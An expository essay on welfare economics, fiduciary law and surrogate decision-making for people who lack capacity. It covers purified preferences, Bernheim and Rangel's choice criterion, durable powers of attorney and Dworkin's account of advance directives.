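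One method of purification is meant for professionals who act for someone else. Infante and colleagues give the example of a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and knows the patient's preferences only from inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 that the physician fit the answers to a model in which people misjudge probabilities and give losses extra weight. She then corrects for both distortions, keeps the model's value for each state of health, and picks the treatment with the highest expected value.

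Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patient said six more years for certain would be exactly as good as a 50% chance of twenty years and a 50% chance of immediate death. If twenty years are worth 1 and immediate death 0, his answer taken at face value makes six years worth 0.5. But his other answers fit a model in which he treats a 50% chance as if it were 42%, which makes six years worth only 0.42. A surgeon then offers an operation that has a 45% chance of giving him twenty years and otherwise kills him. Without it he will live for six. The physician should refuse the operation if she takes his answer at face value, because 0.45 is less than 0.5, but go ahead if she uses the purified figure, because 0.45 is more than 0.42.

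The correction is right if the patient misjudged the odds. But if he had thought it over and was reluctant to gamble with his life, the physician has overruled him while believing that she was following his wishes. An interviewer can point out the inconsistency to a patient who is awake and let him reconsider, but if the patient is unconscious, the physician has to decide which parts of his answers were errors.

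### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object that purification relies on the assumption that people have underlying preferences that don't vary with framing, even though their choices do. They call the supposed owner of these preferences the *inner rational agent*, and think economists implicitly picture it as trapped inside a psychological shell.

Infante and colleagues discuss a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a second man, SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. They know of no formula for working out from those facts which option is better, so they suppose that reasoning does not settle the question. SuperReasoner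 still feels drawn to whichever option is more prominent, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. If they are right, perfect reasoning need not remove the effect of the display, and Joe's choices need not be errors.

If a rational person must always have a preference, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and nobody could say which one he would invent or why it should count as Joe's.

Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes. Someone who pays more than she needs to for the same electricity is making a mistake, which anyone can see by comparing prices. But nobody can identify a mistaken choice between cake and fruit this way, because there is no outside ranking of the two.

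The "Econ" in the title of Hausman's *On the Econ within* (2016) is a nickname for the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Hausman questions three criticisms he finds in the argument: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of satisfying such preferences. In his version of the example, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer from this that Joe would prefer the fruit if he made no mistake, without imagining someone inside him who weighs the options.

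Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply by adding detail to the story. Joe cares about his health and his waistline, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about their resolutions. In front of the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. In the cafeteria, he would regret it if he had brought only enough money for fruit. He weighs the same things in both places but reaches different conclusions. Asking him which conclusion reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is. They conclude that there is no general reason to expect such stable preferences to exist.

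This is convincing about Joe, who seems as much himself in the cafeteria as at the mirror. It's less convincing about the smoker if he wants to quit even while lighting a cigarette, because he is then never in a mood in which he approves of smoking.

An article from the London School of Economics suggests that basic desires, such as those for health or tasty food, are vague, and that there may be several permissible ways to trade them off. An observer should therefore look for specific grounds, such as a false belief, before calling an inconsistent choice by someone like Joe a mistake. This partly helps an agent, because if neither cake nor fruit is uniquely right for Joe, she doesn't wrong him by buying either.

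On one later defence of purification, a person's purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of her whose attitudes fit together but are otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. This defence needs no inner agent, and it doesn't matter how she would come to have the purified preferences. She might reason her way to them, or a friend might point out a conflict among her attitudes.

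Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that he must take the fruit to do so, knows the choice is his, and intends to take the cake. His attitudes would fit together if he switched his intention from cake to fruit, but also if he gave up on staying healthy. Each is a single change, and coherence alone doesn't favour either, so the defence chooses between them using the common belief that health is generally good for people. It also treats the coherent Joe's preferences only as evidence of what is good for the actual Joe, who may never have them. Both moves are sensible, but they require some prior view of what is good for people, and many economists had hoped that purified preferences would let them avoid taking one.

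### Ranking only what choices never reverse

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes ranking a person's options by her choices, without reconstructing hidden preferences. One option ranks above another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices between the two conflict, they stay unranked.

To state this exactly, write *X* for the set of available options and *d* for the conditions of the choice, such as its timing or the way someone presents the options. *C*(*X*, *d*) contains whatever the person is willing to choose from *X* under *d*. Then

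*x* ranks above *y* if and only if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any relevant choice in which both are available.

The word "relevant" allows an analyst to discard some choices first. Bernheim and Rangel would discard those in which the person misperceived her options, perhaps because her attention or memory failed. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which is not evidence that the visitors want to be hit by a car.

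Joe can show how it works. Say that on three days the cafeteria offers him fruit, cake and a stale roll.

| Conditions | What Joe takes |
|---|---|
| Fruit at the front | Fruit |
| Cake at the front | Cake |
| Joe has left his glasses at home and thinks the roll is fresh | Stale roll |

If the analyst keeps all three choices, nothing ranks above anything else, because Joe has taken each item when the other two were available. If she discards the third choice, fruit and cake both rank above the roll, but neither ranks above the other, because Joe has chosen each over the other. An agent who buys Joe's lunch therefore knows to avoid the roll but has no guidance on choosing between fruit and cake.

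The criterion also leaves the 100 and the 110 unranked for the woman who plans to wait but changes her mind on the day.

Their criterion has the useful property that its rankings are never circular. If Joe picks apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, and cherries over apples, he still has to take something when he faces all three. If he takes the apple, he has taken an apple when cherries were available, so cherries no longer rank above apples. Taking a banana or a cherry would break the circle in the same way. An agent who kept exchanging one option for a higher-ranked one could therefore never end up back where she started.

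Deciding which of a person's choices to discard takes evidence from outside those choices, and there is some for smokers. Bernheim and Rangel argue from neuroscience that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters cues associated with the substance. They would set aside choices made near those cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. They would count a smoker's decision on a calm morning to pay for a stop-smoking clinic, but might disregard his decision to accept a cigarette in a bar.

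For the man who sends money to callers, the criterion could exclude most of the past year's behaviour as evidence of his best interests. If his daughter can show that he had forgotten the earlier payments, then he made the later ones without remembering relevant facts. His December gifts would still count, but they don't settle how much he should give now that he may need to pay for care.

### Recent defences and proposals

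Fumagalli defends the modest informed-desire theory against the objection about inner agents. He argues that economists can check whether preferences are informed and consistent without saying anything about the process that produced them. He counts Bernheim and Rangel's method as one way to do this. When choices vary with the framing, economists can often give a range for what something is worth to a person. If she would pay $3 for the mug in one framing and $7 in another, economists can say it is worth between $3 and $7 to her, which is enough to advise her against paying $10.

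He also cites experiments in which people who make circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, revise them once they notice the problem. Economists can also draw on evidence besides choices, including eye-tracking, which shows whether someone looked at an option, and factual questions that test whether she understood it. He concedes that widespread inconsistency could defeat the method but thinks it is rare. That may be true of the general population, but it is a less safe assumption about people with dementia, who may be unable to follow an explanation of how their choices conflict.

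Fumagalli goes further than the evidential view and holds that well-being *consists in* satisfying informed preferences. Hausman objects that working out what someone would prefer if informed is different from working out what is good for her. Fumagalli replies that many cases are uncontested, since people's informed preferences are often about things that most theories count as good for them. But these cases don't favour either view, because someone who holds the evidential view would also expect informed preferences to usually match what is good for a person.

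Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists have to rely on values when people's choices are inconsistent, and should say which ones. They most want to keep *normative individualism*, which holds that an option can be better for a person only if she would choose it in at least one context, and that it is better if she would choose it in every context. A theorist who defines welfare in advance, for example as pleasure, may violate this principle by recommending something the person would never choose.

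Normative individualism leaves Joe's case open. Economists who want a stable measure of welfare have to say that one of the two, cake or fruit, is better for him wherever the cafeteria puts them. Those who believe in *consumer sovereignty*, the principle that people's own choices settle what is best for them, have to say that the answer changes with the display. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker principle, that we should defer to a choice only if the person knows about the irrelevant factors that influence it. Knowing is not always enough, since the smoker understands what a craving does to him. But an agent can put their proposal into practice by telling Joe about the display and seeing what he takes.

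The man on the telephone has paid in every context on record, so an agent who considered only those contexts might conclude that paying is better for him. She also needs to know what he would do if someone sat beside him and reminded him of yesterday's call. On a good day, he may still be able to tell her, provided he keeps the reminder in mind long enough to use it.

### When there is little left to idealise

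Informed-desire theories and purification both add something to the actual person, but the amount varies widely. A woman who missed a letter about a cheaper electricity tariff needs one fact. The man on the telephone needs to remember his recent payments, know what he has left, and be more suspicious of strangers. That is a lot to add, but he would keep his old loyalties. His daughter would probably recognise the resulting man, who gives to his charity in December and hangs up on most callers.

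The man who enjoys the records would need language, memory and an understanding of his illness before he could form a view about his heart valve. With these added, he would be either the cellist of twenty years ago or someone largely invented by whoever idealised him. Some philosophers have a similar worry about ideal theories even when the person is healthy. Fumagalli quotes Tyler Cowen's remark that a self with a radically different brain is "a different individual altogether" and so cannot judge the original person's welfare.

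Fumagalli thinks his modest theory avoids this worry because it requires so much less. But it counts only preferences that a person can form, and this man can't form one about surgery. The theory therefore gives his surrogate no guidance on that decision, although it may still give some about the records.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that their method is limited for people with Alzheimer's disease, other dementias or severe brain injuries. Nearly every choice these people make may be suspect, and their choices are then not enough to judge their welfare by. Bernheim and Rangel suggest also using the choices of people whose decision-making is sound but who are otherwise similar, for example in what gives them pleasure or distress. This could work reasonably well for small matters such as music or food. It is less suited to the decision about the heart valve, because a healthy man who shares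 the patient's taste in music would be deciding about a very different life.

A person who never had capacity has no earlier self to restore. A woman of forty with a profound intellectual disability from birth may love warm water, hate sudden noise, and brighten when her sister visits. If we imagine her with ordinary powers of reasoning, we also have to imagine what she would have come to believe and care about over forty years. She might have been devout or an atheist, cautious or a gambler. Nothing about her favours one of these over another, so any answer would come from whoever was imagining her.

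A defender of informed-desire theories could ask instead what an idealised version of the woman would want for her as she is. Presumably that adviser would want her to be comfortable and healthy, to swim often and to see her sister. But any well-informed and kind stranger would want the same for her, so it makes no difference whether the adviser is an idealised version of her.

Hedonists' and list theorists' accounts are much easier to apply to the woman because they can start from her as she is. But a hedonist would have to approve of a drug that kept her pleasantly drowsy all day if it gave her more pleasure overall than swimming and her sister's visits. A list theorist can object that she would lose her sister's company, but then has to explain why companionship belongs on this woman's list and whether education does too. Neither can settle the matter by asking what she would have chosen.

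## Why an agent is most wanted when a person cannot act

The woman who loves warm water has never been able to manage her own money or agree to her own medical treatment, so other people have always acted for her. A surgeon who pays an accountant to do her tax return could probably do it herself if she gave up a few weekends. An agent who watched both women's behaviour would learn a good deal about what the surgeon wants done with her money, but almost nothing about what the other woman would want done with hers.

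### Ways of being unable to act

People who lack decision-making capacity leave very different evidence of their interests. A newborn has made no choices. His mother can tell from his crying that he is hungry or in pain, but a trustee cannot use it to decide how to invest his inheritance. A woman in a coma makes no choices now, but she may have made them for forty years while she was well. A man with dementia has a similar past and is still making choices. Even if he forgets to make payments, what he leaves on his plate is decent evidence of what he likes to eat.

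When people lack expertise, their behaviour is usually a better guide to what they want than to how to get it. Suppose a father saves every month for his daughter's university fees and puts the money in a fund that charges far too much. His saving is good evidence that he wants to pay for her education, but he may have chosen the fund only because he didn't compare charges. A good adviser would help him save for the same purpose in a cheaper fund.

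People who cannot act only because they are busy or away are the easiest to act for. Like the woman with the broken hip, a soldier who asks her brother to sell her car while she is posted abroad still knows what she wants, and he can phone her if he is unsure.

When a person has poor self-control, the evidence about their best interests conflicts, as it did for the woman who planned to wait for the 110 and then took the 100. A gambler might arrange on Monday for his wages to go straight into savings, then withdraw them on Saturday to bet.

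A person may also be unable to check how well her agent serves her. Frankel observes in *Fiduciary duties* that a defendant may lose his case even though his lawyer performed brilliantly, and that it may take years to discover that a will is faulty. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* makes a similar point about AI assistants, whose users cannot see the training data or the developer's evaluations. A user's behaviour is still evidence of her interests, but her continued use of the assistant is weak evidence that it serves them.

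| What the person lacks | Past behaviour | Present behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, in infancy | None | Shows comfort and distress |
| Capacity, in a coma | Often informative | None |
| Capacity, in dementia | Often informative | Informative about simple likes, poor on complex decisions |
| Expertise | Informative about aims | Informative about aims |
| Time or presence | Informative | Informative |
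| Self-control | Conflicting | Conflicting |
| Means of checking the agent | Informative about interests | Informative about interests, but not about the agent's performance |

One person can have several of these difficulties at once. The man who pays every caller struggles with some decisions about money, and would also struggle to notice if his bill-paying service cheated him.

### Two justifications for fiduciary duties

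The soldier's brother can't sell her car without the keys and the papers, and once he has them he could sell it cheaply to a friend. Frankel's account starts from this kind of risk. Fiduciaries need power over a person or her property to do their work, and they can use that power for other purposes. In Frankel's example, a client stands to gain $5 by handing over $100, but there is a 50% chance that the fiduciary will steal the money. No sensible client would agree, because with these sums the arrangement is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is below about 5%. The client could reduce the risk by watching the fiduciary all day, but then she might as well do the work herself.

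Benthall and Shekman, who also cite the legal scholar Paul Miller, say the most common explanation for fiduciary duties is that entrusting power to someone makes a person vulnerable. This helps explain an unusually strict remedy, under which a fiduciary must hand over any improper profit even if the client lost nothing. A rule that required the client to prove a loss would give her little protection if she couldn't easily detect one.

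Easterbrook and Fischel argue in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993) that there is nothing special about fiduciary duties. They define a fiduciary relation as a contract with "unusually high costs of specification and monitoring". A client can't write down what her investment manager should do in every possible market, so the duty of loyalty stands in for the missing terms. In a dispute, a judge works out what they would have agreed to if bargaining had been cheap. Easterbrook and Fischel say the duties have no moral basis, and that actual agreements always prevail over implied ones.

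An invented case in Nay (2023), *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, shows how hard it is to specify even a simple aim. An AI adviser aims to maximise a client's expected wealth at retirement. It adopts an extremely risky strategy, because very large gains in a few outcomes can raise the average even if she ends up poor in most others. Its designers change the goal to maximising the chance of a comfortable minimum. The next client retires with investments that are nominally worth a lot, but she can't sell them without driving their price down to almost nothing. The designers could add a requirement that the investments be easy to sell, but they would probably leave out something else.

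The contract account works well for people who lack expertise, time or a means of checking. A patient doesn't know enough about surgery to specify each step, and the soldier can't decide everything by phone. The account can also cover poor self-control, since the gambler can make an agreement on a calm morning. But it doesn't fit a newborn, who has never bargained with anyone. A judge who asked what the newborn would have agreed to would really be deciding what is good for him, because he has no views about money.

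A defender of the contract account can reply that somebody else made the deal. Langbein (1995), in *The Contractarian Basis of the Law of Trusts*, argues that a trust is a deal between the person who provides the property and the trustee who manages it. If a grandmother leaves money in trust for the newborn, he benefits from a deal he took no part in. This is a good reply when someone has made such a deal, but it is much less convincing when a court appoints a guardian for a man who never made any arrangements.

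Vulnerability explains the newborn's case more directly, because someone else has power over his life and he can neither notice nor object if they abuse it. But power over someone's interests doesn't by itself make a relationship fiduciary. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* points out that employers have a lot of discretion over their employees' welfare without being their fiduciaries, and argues that a fiduciary must also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the other person's interest.

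A newborn does not entrust anything to anyone either. In a 1983 article, Frankel classed parent and child as a relation of status, which people enter and leave largely as the law determines. She contrasted this with fiduciary relations, in which the person who needs the service can often choose a fiduciary and negotiate terms. Frankel's account and the contract account therefore both fit a capable adult who hires help better than they fit someone who can't act at all. The law does treat guardians as fiduciaries, but incapacity is not the only reason for fiduciary duties, or even the usual one.

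Incapacity makes a fiduciary's duties harder to set aside. Frankel argues that a client who can bargain for herself can waive most of them, provided that the fiduciary warns her that she can't rely on him in the matter and gives her the information she needs. A capable woman can therefore let her agent hire his own son to repair her flat, once he has given her that warning and told her the price. If she had lost the capacity to make that decision, her permission wouldn't release him from his duty to avoid the conflict of interest.

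### Why ordinary agency fits incapacity badly

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which the principal and agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes such an agent as an extension of the principal, unlike fiduciaries who act as substitutes and judge her best interests for her. The agent has to interpret the principal's instructions as he reasonably thinks she would wish at the time he acts.

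This suits the soldier and her brother. But a woman in a coma can't give instructions or dismiss her agent, and she has no present wishes for him to interpret. Under common law, the rules built up by judges, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost capacity, on the reasoning that nobody should keep an agent she can no longer oversee. Schmitt and Hatfield (1991) point out in *The Durable Power of Attorney: Applications and Limitations* that this took the agent away just when she needed him most.

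Courts often upheld what agents did anyway. *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency* (Meiklejohn, 1986) describes the case of Lionel Campbell, who gave his son a general power of attorney in 1965. Eleven years later, Campbell had a cerebral haemorrhage and lost capacity. The next day, his son used Campbell's money to buy a government bond with a face value of $200,000, apparently for about $155,000. The bond paid only 3.5% interest, but if its owner died, the estate could use it at face value to pay federal estate tax.

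Campbell died 23 days after the purchase. The government refused to accept the bond at face value, arguing that the son's authority had ended when his father lost capacity and that the bond had never belonged to Campbell. The court sided with the estate, which probably saved about $20,000. The court stressed that the son could not have known, when he bought the bond, how long his father would be incapacitated.

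The purchase was clever, but it is an odd example of serving a principal. The bond helped Campbell's heirs, and if he had lived another twenty years it would have been a poor investment for him. Buying it served his interests only if they include what happens to his heirs, or if he cared about leaving them more money and his son was right to act on that.

Meiklejohn also found that judges were less accommodating when asked whether an agent should *continue* to act. In one California case, an 87-year-old man had authorised his son to run his business and then lost capacity. The court upheld an order that stopped the son from interfering with his father's property. So a court might approve an agent's past transactions but not let him make any more.

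The American Law Institute has since softened the rule. Under its 2006 text, a principal's loss of capacity ends an agent's authority only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. The principal can also state in writing that the agent's authority will continue.

### Arrangements that outlast capacity

A *durable power of attorney* is a power of attorney that continues after the principal loses capacity. Virginia passed the first statute of this kind in 1954, according to *The Durable Power of Attorney: Defining the Agent's Duties*. American model legislation followed in 1969, and its drafters described it as "a form of senility insurance", intended for people who couldn't afford to set up a trust. At first, a power was durable only if the document said so. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act reversed this, making a power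 durable unless the document says otherwise, according to the official comment published by the Iowa Legislature.

Some powers of attorney take effect as soon as the principal signs, while a *springing* power takes effect only when she loses capacity. Springing powers protect people who don't want anyone handling their money yet. But somebody first has to establish that the principal has lost capacity, which could take time if she is declining gradually and has good days and bad days.

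A principal who has lost capacity can't revoke a durable power. The same limit applies to the equivalent in England and Wales, the *lasting power of attorney*, which can cover personal welfare as well as money. The person may revoke it while he has capacity to do so, according to official notes quoted in Community Care Inform's *Section 13*. This keeps the agent in place when the principal needs one, but it also prevents the principal from removing a bad agent. The Office of the Public Guardian, which registers these powers, handled more than 11,000 reported concerns in a year, according to its blog post *Investigations at OPG* (2026). Only about a third fell within its legal powers to act. A reported concern isn't proof of abuse, and some abuse probably goes unreported, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents are disloyal.

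If someone loses capacity without having appointed an agent, a court can appoint a *guardian*, or a *deputy* in England and Wales, though it can choose someone she would never have picked. Meiklejohn reports a widespread view that guardianship proceedings were humiliating, expensive and cumbersome, which was a large part of the appeal of durable powers.

The two arrangements can also conflict. Under the older American model law, a court-appointed guardian of a person's property could revoke the durable power of attorney she had signed. Schmitt and Hatfield warn that people who dislike her agent could use guardianship proceedings to defeat her choice. They suggest that she also nominate her agent as guardian in the power of attorney, since the court should normally follow her nomination.

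A *trust* avoids the problem of lapsing authority in another way. The person who sets it up, called the settlor, transfers property to a trustee, who manages it for a beneficiary. The settlor may also be the beneficiary, so a woman can put her savings in trust for her own old age. Because the trustee legally owns the property, his authority doesn't end if she loses capacity. But the trust covers only the property she has transferred, so it gives him no say over her medical treatment.

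Advance commitments can also restrain someone who still has capacity. Suppose the gambler gives his wages to his sister and tells her to refuse him on race days, however much he begs. This arrangement is weak under ordinary agency law, because he can revoke her authority whenever he likes, even if he has promised not to, and until then she must follow his lawful instructions. A durable power doesn't help either, because he can revoke it as long as he has capacity. It would restrain him only if he lost the capacity to revoke it, as someone with bipolar disorder might during a severe manic episode.

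A trust could hold the gambler to his plan if he gave up the right to cancel the trust or take the money back. The trustee could then refuse to give him money on race day, but could also refuse when his boiler bursts, unless the terms allowed for emergencies. The phone limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment were milder because people could loosen them from the following day. Enforcing a person's earlier plan against his present wishes is easier to defend when it delays him by a day than when it holds him to a transfer he can never undo.

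### When delegation pays

A simple model shows why incapacity can make an agent so valuable. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *q* be the chance that a person's own choice serves her interests, and *a* the chance that an agent's choice does. Let *c* be the cost of delegation, including fees, effort and losses from disloyalty, measured on the same scale. A cost of 0.05 is then as bad as losing five percentage points of the chance of a good decision. Delegation pays when

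*a* − *c* > *q*.

| Person and agent | *q* | *a* | *c* | *a* − *c* | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable person, good agent | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Incapacitated person, good agent | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| Incapacitated person, agent copies current behaviour | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Incapacitated person, well-informed agent, unchecked disloyalty | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
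| Incapacitated person, copying agent, unchecked disloyalty | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The capable person's agent chooses slightly better than she does, but not by enough to make having an agent worthwhile. The incapacitated person gains a lot from having one, even though his agent is less reliable than hers, because his own choices would serve him so badly.

That gain disappears if the agent only copies what he does now. A perfect copy has *a* equal to *q*, so delegating to it loses exactly *c* for any principal. A capable person might still pay for a copy to save herself trouble. For the man who pays every caller, a copy would make the same payments faster, and he would have to pay for the copy too. To get close to 0.8, his agent would need information beyond his current behaviour, such as what he gave before he fell ill or what he says when somebody reminds him of yesterday's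 call.

In the model, unchecked disloyalty removes a third of the incapacitated person's gain from delegating, but he is still better off delegating as long as *c* is below 0.5. Someone who can't act for himself may therefore be better off with a relative who skims his account than with nobody. This doesn't excuse the relative, who should be judged against a loyal agent. The model may understate the danger, because an agent who can take a little unnoticed may be able to take everything. In Frankel's example, the client could lose twenty times what she stood to gain.

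The values of *c* and *q* are also related. A person whose illness makes him choose badly is often less able to check an agent too, so the harm from disloyalty tends to rise along with the benefit of help. Whether delegation is worth more to him than to a capable person depends on which rises faster.

### Who wants an agent?

The model's capable person would do better on her own, but capable people often hire agents, partly because *q* varies between decisions. The surgeon may choose well at work and still have a poor chance of drafting a valid will. Benthall and Shekman make the related point that it would be inefficient for everyone to acquire a doctor's or lawyer's expertise whenever they needed it.

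A capable person may also want an agent for convenience. If avoiding the job were worth 0.05 to her, her loss of 0.03 would become a gain of 0.02. The Transparency Project's *Lasting powers of attorney in the news* notes that people with full capacity can use financial powers of attorney because they are going abroad, have a physical impairment or have lost interest in managing their money. Their agents could often ask them what they want.

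If "wanted" means that people ask for an agent, it is therefore doubtful that they want one most when they can't act. There is no good count of such requests across all these situations, but people often ask for help with incapacity years before it begins. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records more than 1.58 million applications for lasting and enduring powers of attorney in the year. That shows large demand for appointed decision-makers, and anyone making a new power must still be capable of doing so. The figure isn't a count of people preparing for dementia, because one person can make separate applications for money and welfare, and some people will use the powers while they still have capacity.

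People who leave it too late to make a lasting power of attorney depend on someone else to make requests on their behalf. In 2018, the Office of the Public Guardian's listed priorities included increasing the uptake of these powers among disadvantaged groups. This suggests officials thought too few people in those groups had one, but it is weak evidence of how many needed one.

The claim is more plausible if "wanted" means *beneficial*. An agent can do more good for someone who would choose badly for himself, provided the agent has better information about his interests and is reasonably loyal. The man who pays every caller is an example, though he might tell his daughter that he is managing well.

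Benefit alone doesn't justify appointing an agent over his objection. If it did, a good accountant could take over the finances of anyone worse with money. The justification also depends on the man's capacity, the size of the likely loss, and whether something less intrusive would work, such as having his daughter sit with him when he pays his bills.

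## Standards for deciding on behalf of someone who cannot

Suppose the man who pays every caller can no longer manage his money, and his daughter does it for him under a power of attorney he signed years ago. In December, a charity he used to support asks for its usual gift. She could look for anything he wrote about such gifts, consider what he would do if he were well, or consider whether giving money away is good for a man who may soon need a care home. These approaches may lead to different decisions, so she needs to know which to follow.

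A *surrogate*, someone who decides for a person without decision-making capacity, can follow either of two main rules. *Substituted judgement* means choosing what the person would have chosen if able, and the *best-interests standard* means choosing what is good for the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the first rests on respect for autonomy, a person's right to run his own life, and the second on beneficence, the duty to do people good.

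An *advance directive* is an instruction that someone gives while she has capacity, for use after she loses it. Some directives only name a surrogate. In others, often called living wills, she states her wishes, such as no life support if she becomes permanently unconscious.

### The usual order

Most medical ethicists and many courts put these in an order of priority:

1. If the person left a directive that covers the decision, follow it.
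2. If not, reconstruct what she would have chosen from her past decisions and values.
3. If that is impossible, do what is good for her.

The order puts autonomy ahead of benefit. A doctor has to accept a capable woman's refusal of surgery even if he thinks it foolish, and it would be odd if he could start following his own opinion as soon as she passed out.

Substituted judgment, which means deciding as the person would have decided, works well for a woman in a coma who lived an ordinary life before her accident. Suppose her kidneys fail and she left no directive. Her sister remembers that the woman nursed their mother through two years of dialysis and said more than once that she would never go through it herself. Her remarks give her sister some evidence of what she would choose, and she has no present wishes that conflict with them.

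Phillips and Wendler, in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, trace the rule to English cases from 1815 onwards. Courts at that time could spend an incapacitated adult's property only for his own benefit, so they could not help his close relatives in need even when he would plainly have wanted them to. Substituted judgement let judges consider what he would have wanted. The daughter's problem with the charity is much the same, since the gift may be what her father would have chosen even if it does nothing for him.

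Taken literally, though, the rule would require a surrogate to copy a person's mistakes. Phillips and Wendler imagine an unconscious patient who, when well, often misjudged probabilities. A surrogate who misjudged the odds in the same way would hardly be respecting him. Another patient always avoided needles and now needs antibiotics through a drip. They suggest that the surrogate choose whatever best promotes the life the patient valued, so it matters whether he objected to needles on principle or was just afraid of them. This is sensible, but it brings back the problem with purified preferences, because the surrogate has to decide which of the patient's habits were errors.

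Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, doubt that substituted judgement has much to do with autonomy. They ask whether the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices still apply when the choice is imaginary. People enjoy being in charge of their lives, but a patient in a coma can't, and someone with dementia would normally get that feeling from having their present wishes met. Making choices also teaches children to make better ones, but it won't restore the capacity of someone with dementia. Broström and Johansson argue that anyone who bases substituted judgement on autonomy needs to explain why a choice that nobody made should have authority, though they don't claim to have a decisive proof against it.

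In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reached a similar view from the opposite starting point. He held that a past decision can bind a surrogate only if the person made it with circumstances like the present ones in mind, and that a guess at what the person would have decided is at most evidence of what is good for them. On this view, the man's thirty years of December gifts aren't an instruction to keep giving after dementia sets in, but they are good evidence of what he cared about, and his daughter should use them that way. Reconstructing a person's choice would then be one way of working out their best interests, and would not take priority as a separate standard.

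### People who never had capacity

The woman who loves warm water and brightens when her sister visits left no directive, and she never made the kind of choice from which a surrogate could infer what she would choose now. Under the usual order of standards, the surrogate therefore decides based on what is good for her.

*Substituted Decision Making and the Dispositional Choice Account* disputes this for patients who will one day gain capacity, such as a premature baby in intensive care. It argues that we can coherently ask what such a patient would choose if capable, even if we can't find out the answer. This may be right, but doctors who must decide whether to keep a baby on a ventilator have no evidence about that baby's values.

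The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that nothing in the idea of best interests limits surrogates to general goods, such as comfort, freedom from pain and recovery of lost abilities. People often take the standard to mean whatever a reasonable person would want, but the encyclopedia notes that surrogates have mostly used it when they knew little about the patient. For example, a woman with a mild intellectual disability may care most about her weekly dance class but be unable to follow the long-term consequences of two treatments for a bone disease. One treatment is slightly more likely to work but will leave her with a stiff knee. A surrogate who compared only the success rates could easily choose that treatment, which would be the wrong choice because, on any reasonable theory of well-being, getting what she cares about is a large part of what is good for her.

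However, what she cares about doesn't settle every question. If she wanted to dance on a broken ankle and couldn't understand that this might end her dancing permanently, her surrogate should stop her so that she can dance later. A careful best-interests judgement may therefore look much like substituted judgement, since both start from the person's own point of view. But the surrogate isn't carrying out an autonomous choice, because this woman has never been able to make one about her treatment.

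### A contented woman who had refused treatment

The usual order causes more serious problems when people had capacity, lost it, and now seem to want something else. The standard example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) retells the story. Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel apparently at random, and seemed unable to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

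Dworkin imagined that Margo, who has dementia, had signed a directive while she was still capable, refusing life-saving treatment if she developed the condition. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that a week of antibiotics would cure. Under the usual order of standards, which puts a directive first, her doctors should let her die.

Dworkin agreed with that answer. He begins with the question of why we should respect a capable person's bad choices. One explanation, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. This view would give Margo's directive little weight, because nobody is a good judge of what will suit them in a condition they have never been in. But Dworkin thinks the view fails even for capable people, because we respect some choices that are not evidence of what is best for the person making them. We let a smoker go on smoking even when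 he agrees that it is bad for him, and we let a patient give up a treatment she needs so that somebody else can have it.

On Dworkin's alternative, the integrity view, autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values, whether or not they do it well. Margo can no longer do this, but she could when she signed the directive, and how her life should end was part of what she was deciding. Ignoring the directive would take that decision away from her. It would therefore bind her doctors even if it were poor evidence of what is good for her now.

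Dworkin tests this with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. After an accident, he does beg. If he is in his right mind, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident has temporarily deranged him, and he will return to his faith when he recovers, they should refuse. In both cases he wants the blood now and will regret it later, but Dworkin thinks only someone in his right mind can revoke an earlier decision, so Margo can't revoke hers.

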